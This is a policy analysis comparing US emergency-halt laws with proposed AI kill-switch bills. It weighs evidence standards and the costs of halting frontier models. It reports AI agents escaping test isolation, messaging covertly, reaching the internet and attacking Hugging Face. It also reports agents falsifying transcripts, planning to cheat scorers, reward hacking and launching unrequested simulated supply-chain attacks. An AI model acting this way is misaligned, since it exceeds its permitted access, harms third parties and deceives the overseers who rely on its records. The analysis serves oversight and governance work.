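American officials already act on forecasts under laws on pesticides, mines, controlled drugs, hazardous waste and drinking water, all of which allow an order before a hearing. The laws differ on how near the danger must be. The waste and water laws are the loosest, because the risk has to exist now but the harm can be years away. The drug law is the strictest, and since 2016 it has required officials to show a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat. The FRONTIER Act is close to the waste laws on timing, but it requires a much larger harm.

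### Five laws and their triggers

| Law | Trigger | Who decides | Hearing | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticides, ordinary suspension | Imminent hazard while a cancellation case runs | Head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Before the order, if the company asks within five days | Until the cancellation case ends |
| Pesticides, emergency suspension | Imminent hazard, and no time for a hearing first | Head of the EPA | Expedited, after the order | Lapses after 90 days unless the EPA starts a cancellation case |
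| Mines, section 107(a) | An imminent danger exists | Federal inspector on the spot | After the order, before a review commission | Until an official finds the danger and its cause gone |
| Controlled drugs | Imminent danger to public health or safety | Attorney General, through the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) | After the order, in the case over the company's registration | Until that case and any appeals end |
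| Hazardous waste, section 7003 | Evidence that waste may present an imminent and substantial endangerment | Head of the EPA, who can issue an order or sue | None in the section | No limit in the section |
| Drinking water, section 1431 | Information that a contaminant may present such an endangerment, and that state and local authorities have not acted | Head of the EPA, who can issue an order or sue | None in the section; the company has 45 days to go to an appeals court | No limit in the section |

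The pesticide law, the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA), separates its steps most carefully. A company needs a registration, a kind of licence, to sell a pesticide. If the product turns out to be dangerous, the EPA can cancel the registration, but the company can demand a formal hearing, which the EPA assumes takes at least 18 months. Section 6(c) (*Administrative review; suspension* in the U.S. Code) lets the agency suspend the registration in the meantime. Before the suspension, the company receives the EPA's findings and can request an expedited hearing, which must start within five days of the request. After the evidence closes, the agency has 17 days to decide. There is no deadline for hearing the evidence, and the EPA expects the whole hearing to take about four months.

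If four months is too long, the EPA can issue an emergency order and hold the hearing while the order is in force. The agency's hearing rules, in the eCFR's *General Rules of Practice for Expedited Hearings*, treat imminent hazard and emergency as separate findings, so a hazard can be imminent without being an emergency.

Mine inspectors have more personal authority than officials under the other laws. Under section 107(a) of the Mine Act, an inspector who finds an imminent danger must order almost everyone out of the affected area. The inspector must sign a written order that describes the dangerous conditions in detail. The mine's operator can apply to the review commission within 30 days, but neither the commission nor a court can temporarily suspend the order. The surface-mining law in *Hodel*, a different statute, did allow temporary relief.

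Section 107(b) covers conditions that are not yet an imminent danger but that existing technology cannot fix, where nobody can give reasonable assurance that further mining will be safe. Officials must then investigate and offer a public hearing before ordering anyone out. The wording fits the case of Calder Labs, the invented developer whose half-trained model tried to copy itself, well. Commerce could argue that nobody knows how to make such a model reliably safe, and that more training might make it worse. If it made that argument under a rule like 107(b), it would have to offer Calder a hearing before ordering a halt.

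### How near the danger must be

Courts read "imminent" in the waste and water laws more broadly than its ordinary sense of "about to happen." According to the EPA's *Updated Guidance on Emergency Authority under Section 1431* (2018), the risk must be imminent but the harm need not be. A chemical in the water supply today can therefore be an imminent endangerment even if the cancers it causes appear decades later.

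The guidance relies on several court decisions. In *U.S. v. Midway Heights County Water District* (1988), a federal court in California found an imminent and substantial endangerment although no one had reported an illness, because the water contained organisms that indicate a risk of serious disease. In *Trinity American Corp. v. EPA* (1998), an appeals court held that the agency did not have to show that anybody was drinking the contaminated water. In *U.S. v. Conservation Chemical Co.* (1985), a court in Missouri held that an endangerment can be "substantial" without being quantified, as long as there is reasonable cause for concern that someone may face a risk of harm.

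The words "may present" loosen the test again. In 1980, Congress changed the waste law's wording from "is presenting" an endangerment to "may present" one, according to a note in the U.S. Code's *Imminent hazard*, and also let the EPA issue orders itself instead of only suing. If drums of solvent were leaking half a mile from a town's well, the EPA would previously have had to show that the leak endangered the well. Now a good reason to suspect that groundwater flows towards the well is probably enough. The Missouri court, interpreting similar words in another waste statute, called the standard especially lenient because officials could act when there "may be" a risk. The drinking water law, in the U.S. Code's *Emergency powers*, requires only "information", where the waste law requires "evidence".

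The EPA tells its staff not to use its emergency power over drinking water against risks that are remote in time, completely speculative or trivial. Staff may, however, consider how long an order takes to work. Polluted groundwater that will not reach a well for several months can still be an imminent hazard, because a cleanup order also takes months to draft, enforce and carry out.

The EPA has an institutional interest in reading its powers broadly, and one stated purpose of the guidance is to encourage staff to use the emergency power over drinking water more. The agency wrote the guidance after its inspector general concluded that the lead crisis in Flint, Michigan, showed a need to clarify that power. The EPA issued its emergency order in Flint only after the city and state had declared an emergency, and by then many of the city's 100,000 residents had been exposed to harmful levels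 of lead. The order came late even though its legal trigger is one of the loosest in American law, so loose wording does not guarantee that officials will act in time.

Courts demand more under the pesticide law. For an ordinary suspension, the EPA must show a substantial likelihood of serious harm during the year or two a cancellation case takes. For an emergency suspension, it must show the same likelihood during the three or four months a suspension hearing takes. The emergency test comes from *Dow Chemical v. Blum* (1979), in which a federal court in Michigan compared an emergency suspension to a temporary restraining order. The court also told the agency to consider how serious, immediate and probable the harm was, how the product benefited the public, and how much information officials had.

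How an agency weighs benefits can decide a case. In October 1986 the EPA used an emergency order to suspend about 300 products containing the weedkiller dinoseb. Four manufacturers asked for a hearing but withdrew within two weeks, according to a Justice Department brief. Growers sued the following April, and a federal appeals court invalidated the emergency suspension in January 1988, according to ELR's summary of *Love v. Thomas* (1988). The EPA did not issue another emergency suspension for almost 40 years. When it did, it quoted the court's phrase "rough and ready balancing" and set out the benefits to growers crop by crop.

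### The weedkiller DCPA

That next order, on August 6, 2024, suspended every product containing DCPA, a weedkiller sold as Dacthal and used mainly on broccoli, Brussels sprouts, cabbage and onions. In 2013 the EPA had told the only manufacturer, AMVAC, to supply more than 20 studies, including the thyroid study that later proved decisive. That study was due in January 2016, but AMVAC submitted it in August 2022, four months after the agency threatened to suspend the registration over the missing data, according to the EPA (2024).

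The study found that a daily dose of 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight disrupted thyroid hormones in rat fetuses, while their mothers showed no thyroid effects at ten times that dose. The fetuses showed no effect at 0.1 milligrams. The agency estimated that some workers who mixed or sprayed DCPA could absorb up to 2.42 milligrams per kilogram, more than twice the dose that affected the fetuses. It normally wants human exposure to be at least 100 times below the dose with no effect, allowing a factor of ten for differences between rats and people and another ten for differences among people. Exposure exceeded that limit in 37 of the 39 handling tasks it examined, even with the best protective equipment. Farmworkers could legally enter a sprayed field after 12 hours, but for many tasks the residue remained a concern for more than 30 days.

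In humans, changes like these can lead to low birth weight, impaired brain development and lower IQ. The EPA did not identify a child whom DCPA had harmed, and it probably never could have, because no one would trace a child's learning difficulty at school back to DCPA used on broccoli. The strongest argument for letting officials act on a forecast is that waiting for confirmed victims might mean never acting.

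In its order, published in the Federal Register (2024), the EPA also considered the costs. It expected that growers of specialty crops such as kale and bok choy could lose up to 20% of their gross revenue, but that shoppers would see almost no effect because imports would keep prices down. AMVAC had stopped selling DCPA that April and offered new restrictions, but the EPA replied that it could not enforce a voluntary halt and that growers still held stocks they could lawfully use.

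The weak point of the EPA's case was its own delay. The agency finished assessing the danger to workers in May 2023 and then negotiated with AMVAC. It could have started an ordinary suspension that year and given AMVAC a four-month hearing, well within the 15 months that passed before it acted. Courts do not treat such a delay as proof that there is no danger, and one bankruptcy court held that it must find an immediate danger if one exists, however slowly the EPA has acted.

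AMVAC told the EPA on August 19, thirteen days after the order, that it would give up its remaining American registrations. On August 28 the agency began cancelling them and was working with the company to return unused stock (EPA 2024). The emergency order had worked, but no hearing officer ever tested the evidence behind it. The dinoseb manufacturers had given up just as quickly. An AI developer with one main product would probably fight harder, although Anthropic got its models back in June 2026 by negotiating.

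### The 2016 change to drug enforcement

Manufacturers, distributors, pharmacies and doctors who handle controlled drugs need a registration from the DEA. The agency ordinarily must give at least 30 days' notice before suspending or revoking one. In an emergency, it can suspend the registration on the day it opens the case. Until 2016, the statute allowed this whenever there was an "imminent danger to the public health or safety" without defining the phrase.

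In April 2016, Congress passed the Ensuring Patient Access and Effective Drug Enforcement Act, which defined the "imminent danger" that allows the DEA to suspend a registration immediately. Under the text now in the U.S. Code's *Denial, revocation, or suspension of registration*, the registrant must have failed to control its drugs properly or to meet its other legal duties. That failure must create a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat that death, serious bodily harm or drug abuse will occur unless the DEA suspends the registration at once.

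This test is hard to meet against a distributor, which ships pills to pharmacies and has no contact with patients. John Mulrooney, the DEA's chief administrative law judge, and Katherine Legel wrote in 2017 that linking a company's violations to an impending death was already an "onerous task", and that the agency now also had to show a substantial likelihood of death.

The DEA issued far fewer immediate suspensions, but most of the decline came before the Act. Justice Department figures reported in the press in 2016 showed dozens of them in fiscal year 2011 and fewer than ten in 2014. Critics blamed the Act for taking away the agency's strongest enforcement tool. Its supporters answered that it only clarified a vague phrase and that the DEA had accepted the wording. Some former DEA officials blamed the agency's own lawyers, who a few years earlier had started to demand more proof before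 approving cases. That explanation better fits the timing of the original decline. The Act could still have kept the number low by turning a cautious internal policy into a legal requirement.

The new definition clearly mattered in *Oak Hill Hometown Pharmacy v. Dhillon* (2019), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia. The DEA suspended a pharmacy on August 6, 2019, because it had filled about 2,000 prescriptions for Subutex, an opioid used to treat addiction. Many of the patients paid cash and had travelled to Pennsylvania to get a prescription. The judge found that the DEA had shown a suspicious pattern but no cases of abuse. He also found that any danger was no longer imminent, because the pharmacy had mostly stopped filling such prescriptions after investigators visited in November 2018, nine months before the suspension. He added that closing a pharmacy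 that treats addiction is a danger to public health.

The judge dissolved the suspension on October 30, nine days after the pharmacy went to court but 85 days after the order. By then wholesalers had ended their agreements with the pharmacy. The government's lawyer admitted he could not say exactly what evidence the agency's head had seen when signing the order. The judge therefore drew his own conclusions from the facts instead of deferring to the agency's. Other federal courts have deferred more, asking only whether a suspension was arbitrary and capricious.

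### How the AI bills compare

The FRONTIER Act's "present or impending" risk resembles the trigger in the waste laws, except that the waste laws don't require a particular number of victims. In *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (1972), a pesticide case, the D.C. Circuit looked for a substantial likelihood of serious harm during the proceedings. A developer would cite that decision to argue that a risk of disaster in several years is not imminent. Commerce would cite *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), an air pollution case in which the same court accepted that "a lesser risk of a greater harm" can endanger the public. The bill's wording is closer to *Ethyl*. Congress could settle the matter by adopting the pesticide approach, which measures imminence against the length of the hearing. A faster procedure would then make the test harder to meet. If a model had a 1% chance each month of causing a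 disaster, the chance would be about 17% over an 18-month case, 4% over a four-month one and 1% over the 30 days that the FRONTIER Act allows for a hearing decision. A 1% chance of mass death might still justify an immediate halt, but officials would have to defend the halt on that figure rather than on 17%.

The AI Kill Switch Act is more like the first half of the drug law's definition, because it requires a past failure but no resulting danger. A clause like the second half would exclude the coding assistant that switched off a logging program. Congress would have to word that clause less strictly than it did in 2016, because an AI developer, like a drug distributor, is usually several steps away from the victim.

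Both bills could also set different triggers for different kinds of orders, as older laws do. The FRONTIER Act already separates orders with advance notice from those without it, but the Kill Switch Act has a single trigger for every measure up to a full shutdown. A step like section 107(b) of the Mine Act, with a hearing first, would suit worrying test results that do not yet point to a specific harm.

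An AI law could also easily copy the requirement of a written finding. If a mine inspector can describe a danger in writing before leaving the site, an official in Washington can do the same for a model and attach the evidence, so that a judge does not have to guess as in *Oak Hill*.

The evidence is much harder to transfer. Toxicologists have decades of experience in predicting human harm from animal studies, and they have agreed safety margins to allow for what they don't know. Nobody has a comparable way to turn Marlow 3's test result, 6 dangerous answers in 50 attempts, into the probability of a blackout. AI testers have the advantage of speed, since they can repeat an experiment on a model in an afternoon, while the EPA waited nine years for its thyroid study.

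Unlike AI developers, pesticide manufacturers must show that their products are safe enough for as long as they are on sale. The EPA can suspend a pesticide's registration just because the company has not supplied a study. It suspended DCPA on this ground in August 2023, after a hearing, and lifted the suspension that November when its manufacturer, AMVAC, sent enough of the missing data. Proving that a study is missing is much easier than proving that a disaster is near. If Congress required AI developers to run particular safety tests, officials could halt a model over a missing result and would seldom need to skip the hearing.

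## What evidence could justify an immediate halt?

The clearest ground for an immediate halt is proof that a model has already acted against systems outside its developer's control. Such proof existed in July 2026, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, but OpenAI did not identify its models as the attackers until a week after the attack ended. A worrying test result is weaker evidence and usually supports a narrower order.

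### How sure officials must be

The table lists the American standards of proof from the least to the most demanding, and shows where the emergency proposals fit.

| Standard | Rough meaning | Familiar use | Emergency proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None named | The official's own judgment | | Both House bills, when the order goes out |
| Reasonable suspicion | Specific facts that suggest a problem | A brief police stop | None |
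| Probable cause | A fair probability | An arrest or search warrant | Perhaps the FRONTIER Act's hearing |
| Substantial evidence | A reasonable person could accept the conclusion | Court review of an agency's facts | ARI's 72-hour order, once in court |
| Preponderance | More likely than not | Most civil lawsuits | None |
| Clear and convincing | Highly probable | Committing someone to a psychiatric hospital | None; the 2024 Center for AI Policy bill uses it only for loosening rules |

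Substantial evidence is a poor standard for an emergency halt order, because courts normally use it to review someone else's decision. The D.C. Circuit applies much the same test to an agency's factual findings when it reviews whether a decision was arbitrary, so a final order under the FRONTIER Act would in effect need substantial evidence too.

For the first decision, most designs, including the 2024 Center for AI Policy bill and the EU's Article 93, rely on the official's judgment.

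The FRONTIER Act sets a standard for the later hearing, where the Secretary of Commerce must show "adequate evidence". The bill doesn't define the phrase, but federal purchasing rules have long let an agency suspend a contractor on adequate evidence, meaning enough information to support a reasonable belief that the contractor did something wrong. In *Horne Brothers v. Laird* (1972), the D.C. Circuit compared this standard to the probable cause that police need for an arrest. Commerce would probably cite that case, since the same court would hear appeals under the bill. A developer could answer that a suspension usually concerns a past act, such as a false invoice, whereas Commerce would be predicting a disaster.

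The bill sets a much higher standard for people injured in a catastrophe, who could sue the model's licensed auditor only for wilful misconduct and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence.

Whichever standard of proof applies, Commerce has to meet it for a claim about risk. Suppose officials are 60% sure that a model has a 2% chance of contributing to a disaster this year. They have met the preponderance standard for that claim, even though they think a disaster is very unlikely. A stricter standard would require them to be surer of the 2% figure, but would not require a higher figure. How a court reads "material" in the bill's definition of catastrophic risk may therefore matter more than how it reads "adequate", and the bill gives no number for either.

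### The July attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI switched off some safeguards to test its models' full ability to exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were supposed to work in isolation found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face looking for help in passing the test.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with the safety group Redwood Research, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack. An unreleased research model did most of it, and Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four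 private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found instances of forbidden internet access. Responders traced a June 27 monitoring alert to agents in a cybersecurity test, but on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the test. After an outage on July 4, the security team repaired the service the agents had misused, but the leaders handling the outage did not know how much the agents were cooperating. Testing resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

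Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous agent had attacked it. The company had already gone to the FBI when OpenAI contacted it about the attack, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, which relayed a Reuters report that OpenAI called inaccurate in places. OpenAI connected the attack to its models on July 20 and told the public the next day.

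Nobody in the federal government is known to have had the information in the table before July 16. The last two columns show whether each bill would have allowed an order if officials had known what the companies knew.

| Date in 2026 | Who knew what | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team had seen agents get round their limits | Arguably | Probably not |
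| June 27 | OpenAI's on-call staff knew that test agents were misusing an internal service | Probably not | Probably not |
| July 16 | Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it | No identified company to order | No identified company to order |
| July 20 | OpenAI knew that its models were responsible | Disputed | Arguably |
| July 25 | OpenAI had stopped the main model | Disputed, and less useful | Probably not |

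Representative Ted Lieu said the attack showed the need for mandatory safeguards, according to his office's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Yet his bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so an identical attack apparently would not trigger it, as Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* pointed out. Homeland Security could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", which another company's servers are not. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could fairly argue that its test qualified.

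The bill applies more clearly to the events of May, assuming that it covers unreleased models. They happened during training, so the exclusion for testing probably would not apply, and bypassing a safety restriction can count as loss of control. OpenAI could answer that loss of control requires an unintended goal, and that its agents were pursuing the assigned goal by forbidden means. Even so, the bill might let officials act over the May incident, which hurt nobody, but not over the attack.

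The conduct is clearly of a kind that the FRONTIER Act lists, but its scale makes an order under the bill harder to justify. Nobody died, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so Commerce would have had to argue that the same model could do much worse if it kept running. That was a reasonable belief on July 20, because agents had gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems a day earlier and the company was still working out what had happened. By July 25 OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the main research model, so an order would have added little. But four days later it found and shut down another version from the same family, according to OpenAI's technical report. An outside inspection under a binding order might have found that version sooner.

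If the reporting period had started on July 20, neither bill would have required a report before OpenAI's own announcement. The FRONTIER Act would have required one by July 23, and the Kill Switch Act by August 4. If Commerce had counted the June 27 discovery as a loss of control, the report would have been due by June 30, eleven days before the main attack. OpenAI would probably have replied that it had not lost control of a test it could end at any time.

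State law might not have required a report. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois. Three of the four kinds of incident in those laws require actual harm, and the fourth requires both deception by the model and a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that officials often cannot judge whether either of the fourth kind's conditions is met without the information a report would contain.

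### What each kind of evidence can show

Harm that has already happened is the best proof that a model can cause it outside a laboratory. But officials may not know whose model was responsible. Hugging Face didn't know for several days whose model had broken into its systems. The date can also be unclear: OpenAI dates the main intrusion to July 11–13, while Hugging Face's analysis puts an agent in its systems about two and a half days before the main attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. Past harm also doesn't prove that more will follow, because the developer may have fixed the cause.

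An unauthorized action that does little damage is more useful for prevention. Unlike a simulated attack, it shows that the model can get past somebody's real defenses. But such actions are no longer rare. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. If every leading developer has had such an incident, officials cannot decide which model to halt on that basis alone.

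Officials would need details of the incident to justify a halt. Arnold and Llerena list questions that nobody outside OpenAI could answer in July, such as how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the models had, and how much effort it took to stop them. Ten days after the announcement, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) were still asking for a briefing. The AI Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security subpoena testimony and documents, which could be as valuable in the first days as the power to halt.

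Training records can show warning signs much earlier, if anyone knows what to look for. OpenAI later found that one of the training runs behind the research model had shown rising rates of unauthorized messaging and of attempts to probe its surroundings. But it used monitoring tools that it had improved after the attack, so officials reading the same records in June might have missed the pattern.

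The records can also be wrong. In about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, METR found that agents had falsified parts of the transcript by making one command look like another. All the examples were small trials, and Greenblatt reports no successful change to the original records. An official relying on records should still ask whether the model could have edited them.

An auditor with access to staff and systems can put such signs in context. Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor can lose its licence if models it approved turn out to be unsafe, unless it reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix. This gives auditors a reason to report problems, but they also have a reason to stay quiet because developers hire them.

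An employee may learn of a problem before any auditor, as the OpenAI team did in May, but usually has only some of the facts and may have a grievance. The bill would require Commerce to review every incident report from a developer, but would let it choose whether to review reports from the public, the channel an employee would use. A single employee's account is rarely enough to justify a halt, but it is a good reason to demand the logs the same day.

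Even experienced investigators with the company's cooperation needed weeks. METR's team spent six days on OpenAI's premises between late July and mid-August and received about 1,300 transcripts. These were so long that the team relied on AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable, to read many of them. OpenAI also set the dates that the team could examine. If Commerce had issued an order on July 21 and OpenAI had asked for a hearing three days later, a decision would have been due by August 23, three days before METR published. The hearing officer would probably have relied heavily on OpenAI's account.

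### Why tests mislead in both directions

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can do something harmful, such as break into a protected computer. Suppose 5 in 100 models like Marlow 3 could help someone attack a power grid, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous models and, by mistake, 20% of the harmless ones. Out of 100 models, the test would flag an average of 4.5 dangerous ones and 19 harmless ones, so a flagged model would have about a 19% chance of being dangerous.

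Marlow 3's failure on one test might justify reasonable suspicion, or at a stretch probable cause. If it also failed a second test that was equally accurate but made its mistakes for unrelated reasons, the chance that it is dangerous would rise to about 52%, and a third such failure would raise it to about 83%. Repeating the original test would add much less, since it would probably make the same mistake again. These figures are invented, and a large part of the problem is that nobody knows the real ones for most AI tests.

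Tests can understate a model's danger when testers fail to draw out its full abilities, a problem researchers call weak elicitation. Testers may allow too little time, use the wrong tools or write poor prompts. Agents that used very large amounts of reasoning effort drove much of the July incident, and by pooling their work they reached results that METR believes none could have reached alone. A short test of one isolated agent would have missed both effects.

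A model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. In July, agents read about how their test worked and acted as though a scorer would examine their transcripts. They were wrong about the scoring, but they planned ways to cheat based on that belief. A model that adjusts its behavior to the scorer could just as easily look harmless in a safety test.

Even an honest test that finds no dangerous answers proves little if the sample is small. If Marlow 3 gave none in 50 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 6%, which would mean many dangerous answers among five million users.

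Tests overstate danger when the simulated target has no staff defending it, or when testers remove the safeguards that customers would face. OpenAI found after the attack that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. OpenAI benefits from that result, but it is plausible. It would have been a strong argument against taking GPT-5.6 Sol away from customers in July.

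The tasks also made the July test unusual. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some had no solution. Ordinary users also set impossible tasks, but seldom with so much computing power.

Inside OpenAI, however, the models were running without safeguards, so testing them that way did not exaggerate the risk. Officials should therefore check whether the test conditions match the activity they want to stop. A bad result with safeguards off is good evidence against running a model without them, even privately, but weak evidence against a public service that keeps them on.

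### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, raised the question even though no attack had occurred. On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical" cyber capability, a threshold in its own safety policy, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) that Astra was its first model at that level. Two days later, it began a limited release, with a public version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

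The designation would not have triggered the AI Kill Switch Act, which requires an incident and not just a capability. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce could have treated the designation as an admission that the model could help make a cyber weapon. To call the risk material, Commerce would also have needed a reason to doubt OpenAI's safeguards. Officials knew of the possible danger 27 days before the release, ample time to give OpenAI notice and hear its answer. Commerce would therefore have struggled to defend issuing an order without notice on September 3, unless it had just learned of a way around the safeguards.

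The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, reported further evidence on September 28. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, a pre-release version of Astra carried out a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others rely on) in 29.2% of simulated runs. Nobody had asked for the attacks, and the targets were outside the assigned task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

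These tests would not count under the Kill Switch Act because they were structured. They are more useful under the FRONTIER Act, though they came 25 days after the release began. The result is hard to dismiss as a quirk of the simulation, since OpenAI's research model attempted a similar attack on the company's own systems in July. The test result best supports a partial order forbidding OpenAI to run Astra, even internally, without working safeguards and close monitoring. Halting the public version would require evidence that its safeguards fail.

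### Halting a training run

A half-trained model can pose a risk of harm even though no customer can use it. In May, during training at OpenAI, agents found other people's exposed login credentials and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face's site. No one had yet decided whether to release the model. The activity did little apparent harm, and OpenAI found no link between it and the July attack, which came more than six weeks later.

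Continued training can also make the behavior worse. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards success. In one case an agent broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied it and received a high reward. Each reward like this makes similar behavior more likely, so a halt prevents some of the danger from developing.

Reinforcement learning requires the developer to run the model constantly. An order under the AI Kill Switch Act to stop running a model would therefore also stop this stage of training, even if the bill does not cover training itself.

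If agents get out through a faulty service, the developer can usually fix the service and continue, so stopping the run is still not the obvious first step. OpenAI tried this during its July tests, and agents were out again within a day of the restart. After a failed repair, officials could reasonably conclude that the developer did not understand the problem, and order a stop until it did. That would be a stronger basis than Commerce had in the hypothetical Calder Labs case, because nobody would have to predict whether the model could get out.

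### Proof of danger or failure to show safety

Both House bills require officials to establish a danger or an incident. The alternative, as in pesticide law, is to allow a halt when the developer cannot show that its model is safe. Developers could show this with a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

The choice of evidence standard would have mattered in July. On June 27, OpenAI could not have shown that its test agents were confined, because its own responders had just found them moving through the network. A rule requiring developers to stop any run they cannot show to be confined would have applied two weeks before the main attack. Officials who had to prove a catastrophic risk would have had a plausible case on July 20, a week after the attack ended.

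A safety case written before the tests began, however, would probably have passed. It would have described an isolated environment with restricted internet access, but the agents got out partly through flaws that nobody knew about. A missing or badly argued case is also little evidence of danger, because the quality of a case depends on the developer's care and skill as well as on the model. A harmless model could fail and a dangerous one could pass. Nobody knows how to prove that a frontier model is safe in general, so an official who wanted a halt could always find a gap.

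A fairer standard would require proof of a few facts that an inspector can check in a day, such as whether agents can reach the internet, whether staff are reading the monitoring alerts, and whether they can stop every copy. If a check failed, the order would halt only the activity that depended on the missing control, and the developer could resume after restoring that control. The standard would apply as soon as somebody found the agents outside their limits, though it would not catch an unknown flaw in advance.

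The FRONTIER Act has a weaker version of this idea. A large developer that failed to publish and follow a plan for assessing catastrophic risk could owe up to $1 million a day, and the Attorney General could ask a court to order compliance. The bill also forbids large developers from training or running a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. But the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the penalty for operating without one is $10,000 a day.

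## How do the costs of a mistaken halt compare with the costs of a late one?

If a model might cause a trillion-dollar disaster, a late halt costs so much more than a mistaken one that officials could reasonably stop even a very large developer on a less than 2% chance of disaster. If the worst plausible harm is $1 billion, stopping that developer would cost more than it could save, and only a narrow restriction makes sense. Officials will rarely know the exact numbers to put into the simple formula behind these results, but they can use it to work out how likely they would have to think the harm is before a halt is worth its cost.

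### The break-even probability

Let K be the cost of a halt and L the harm that officials fear, both in dollars. Let p be the probability that the harm happens during the order's term if nobody intervenes, and e the share of it that the halt would prevent. On average the halt saves p × e × L, so it pays when

p × e × L > K

Dividing both sides by e × L gives the break-even probability:

p > K / (e × L)

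A hypothetical developer with sales running at $65 billion a year would lose about $8 billion if officials stopped all its models for 45 days, the longest provisional order under the FRONTIER Act. For comparison, OpenAI's sales were running at roughly $50 billion a year at the end of November, according to a Wall Street Journal figure repeated in Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026). This example assumes that the halt would prevent half the harm, because some attackers would already have what they needed or would switch to another model.

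An $8 billion halt that would prevent half of a $1 trillion harm breaks even when the probability of harm is 8 / (0.5 × 1,000), or 1.6%. For a $1 billion harm the result is 1,600%, so the halt would cost more than it saved even if the harm were certain. A restriction costing $160 million, perhaps a block on one kind of request that brings in 2% of sales, would be worth its cost against the $1 billion harm at probabilities above 32% if it also prevented half the harm. The table includes harms between these two sizes and the training run at the invented Calder Labs, where 45 days of idle chips cost $324 million.

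| Measure, lasting 45 days | Cost | $1 billion harm | $10 billion harm | $100 billion harm | $1 trillion harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full halt of the $65 billion developer | $8 billion | Never pays | Never pays | 16% | 1.6% |
| Halt of Calder's training run | $324 million | 65% | 6.5% | 0.65% | 0.065% |
| Narrow restriction | $160 million | 32% | 3.2% | 0.32% | 0.032% |

The FRONTIER Act would allow the same orders against a $1 billion harm as against one a thousand times larger. Commerce could therefore lawfully order a full halt that made no economic sense, and the bill's provision for partial orders matters most in those cases. The AI Kill Switch Act has an even lower threshold for economic damage, but an order can't prevent damage that has already happened. The comparison should count the harm that could come next, and use the size of the first incident only to help estimate it.

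A 1.6% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster within 45 days is a high risk, equivalent to about 12% over a year if the danger stayed the same. An official who thinks the 45-day risk is much lower than 1.6% should not order a full halt of a company this size.

Even if an official used the formula perfectly, most of the halts they ordered would be mistaken. At the break-even point, 98 of every 100 halted models would not have caused a disaster. Officials would issue about 125 orders, at a total cost of $1 trillion, for each trillion-dollar disaster they prevented.

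Delay lowers e, the share of the harm that a halt would prevent. If officials act so late that e is only a tenth, the break-even probability for the trillion-dollar case rises from 1.6% to 8%. Once the harm is complete, e is zero and a halt costs $8 billion without preventing any harm.

### Why lost revenue is the wrong cost

A halted developer's lost revenue is easy to find, but it overstates what society loses for two reasons. The developer saves the electricity and some of the computing it would have used to serve customers, and many of those customers buy from a competitor instead. OpenAI's share of business spending, compared with Anthropic's, rose from about 20% in January 2026 to nearly 60% in the weeks after GPT-6 came out, then fell back to the mid-30s, according to Freedom Bunker. The data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where switching models is unusually easy, so the average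 company probably switches more slowly, but much of a halted developer's lost revenue would still go to rivals.

Revenue also understates the loss, because customers usually get more value from a product than they pay for it. Some cannot switch to another product in the first few days. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) warns that a sudden shutdown could disrupt any business without a second model ready to take over.

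A better measure adds what customers lose to the profit the developer loses and subtracts what rivals gain. Suppose customers value the model at twice its price, and serving them costs half the price. If $6 billion of the $8 billion in spending moves to rivals, and switching costs those customers a tenth of what they spend, they lose $0.6 billion. The customers who cannot switch lose a service worth $4 billion to them, but serving them would have cost $1 billion. The total loss is $3.6 billion, and the break-even probability against a trillion-dollar harm falls to about 0.7%. If nobody could switch, the loss would be $12 billion and the break-even probability 2.4%.

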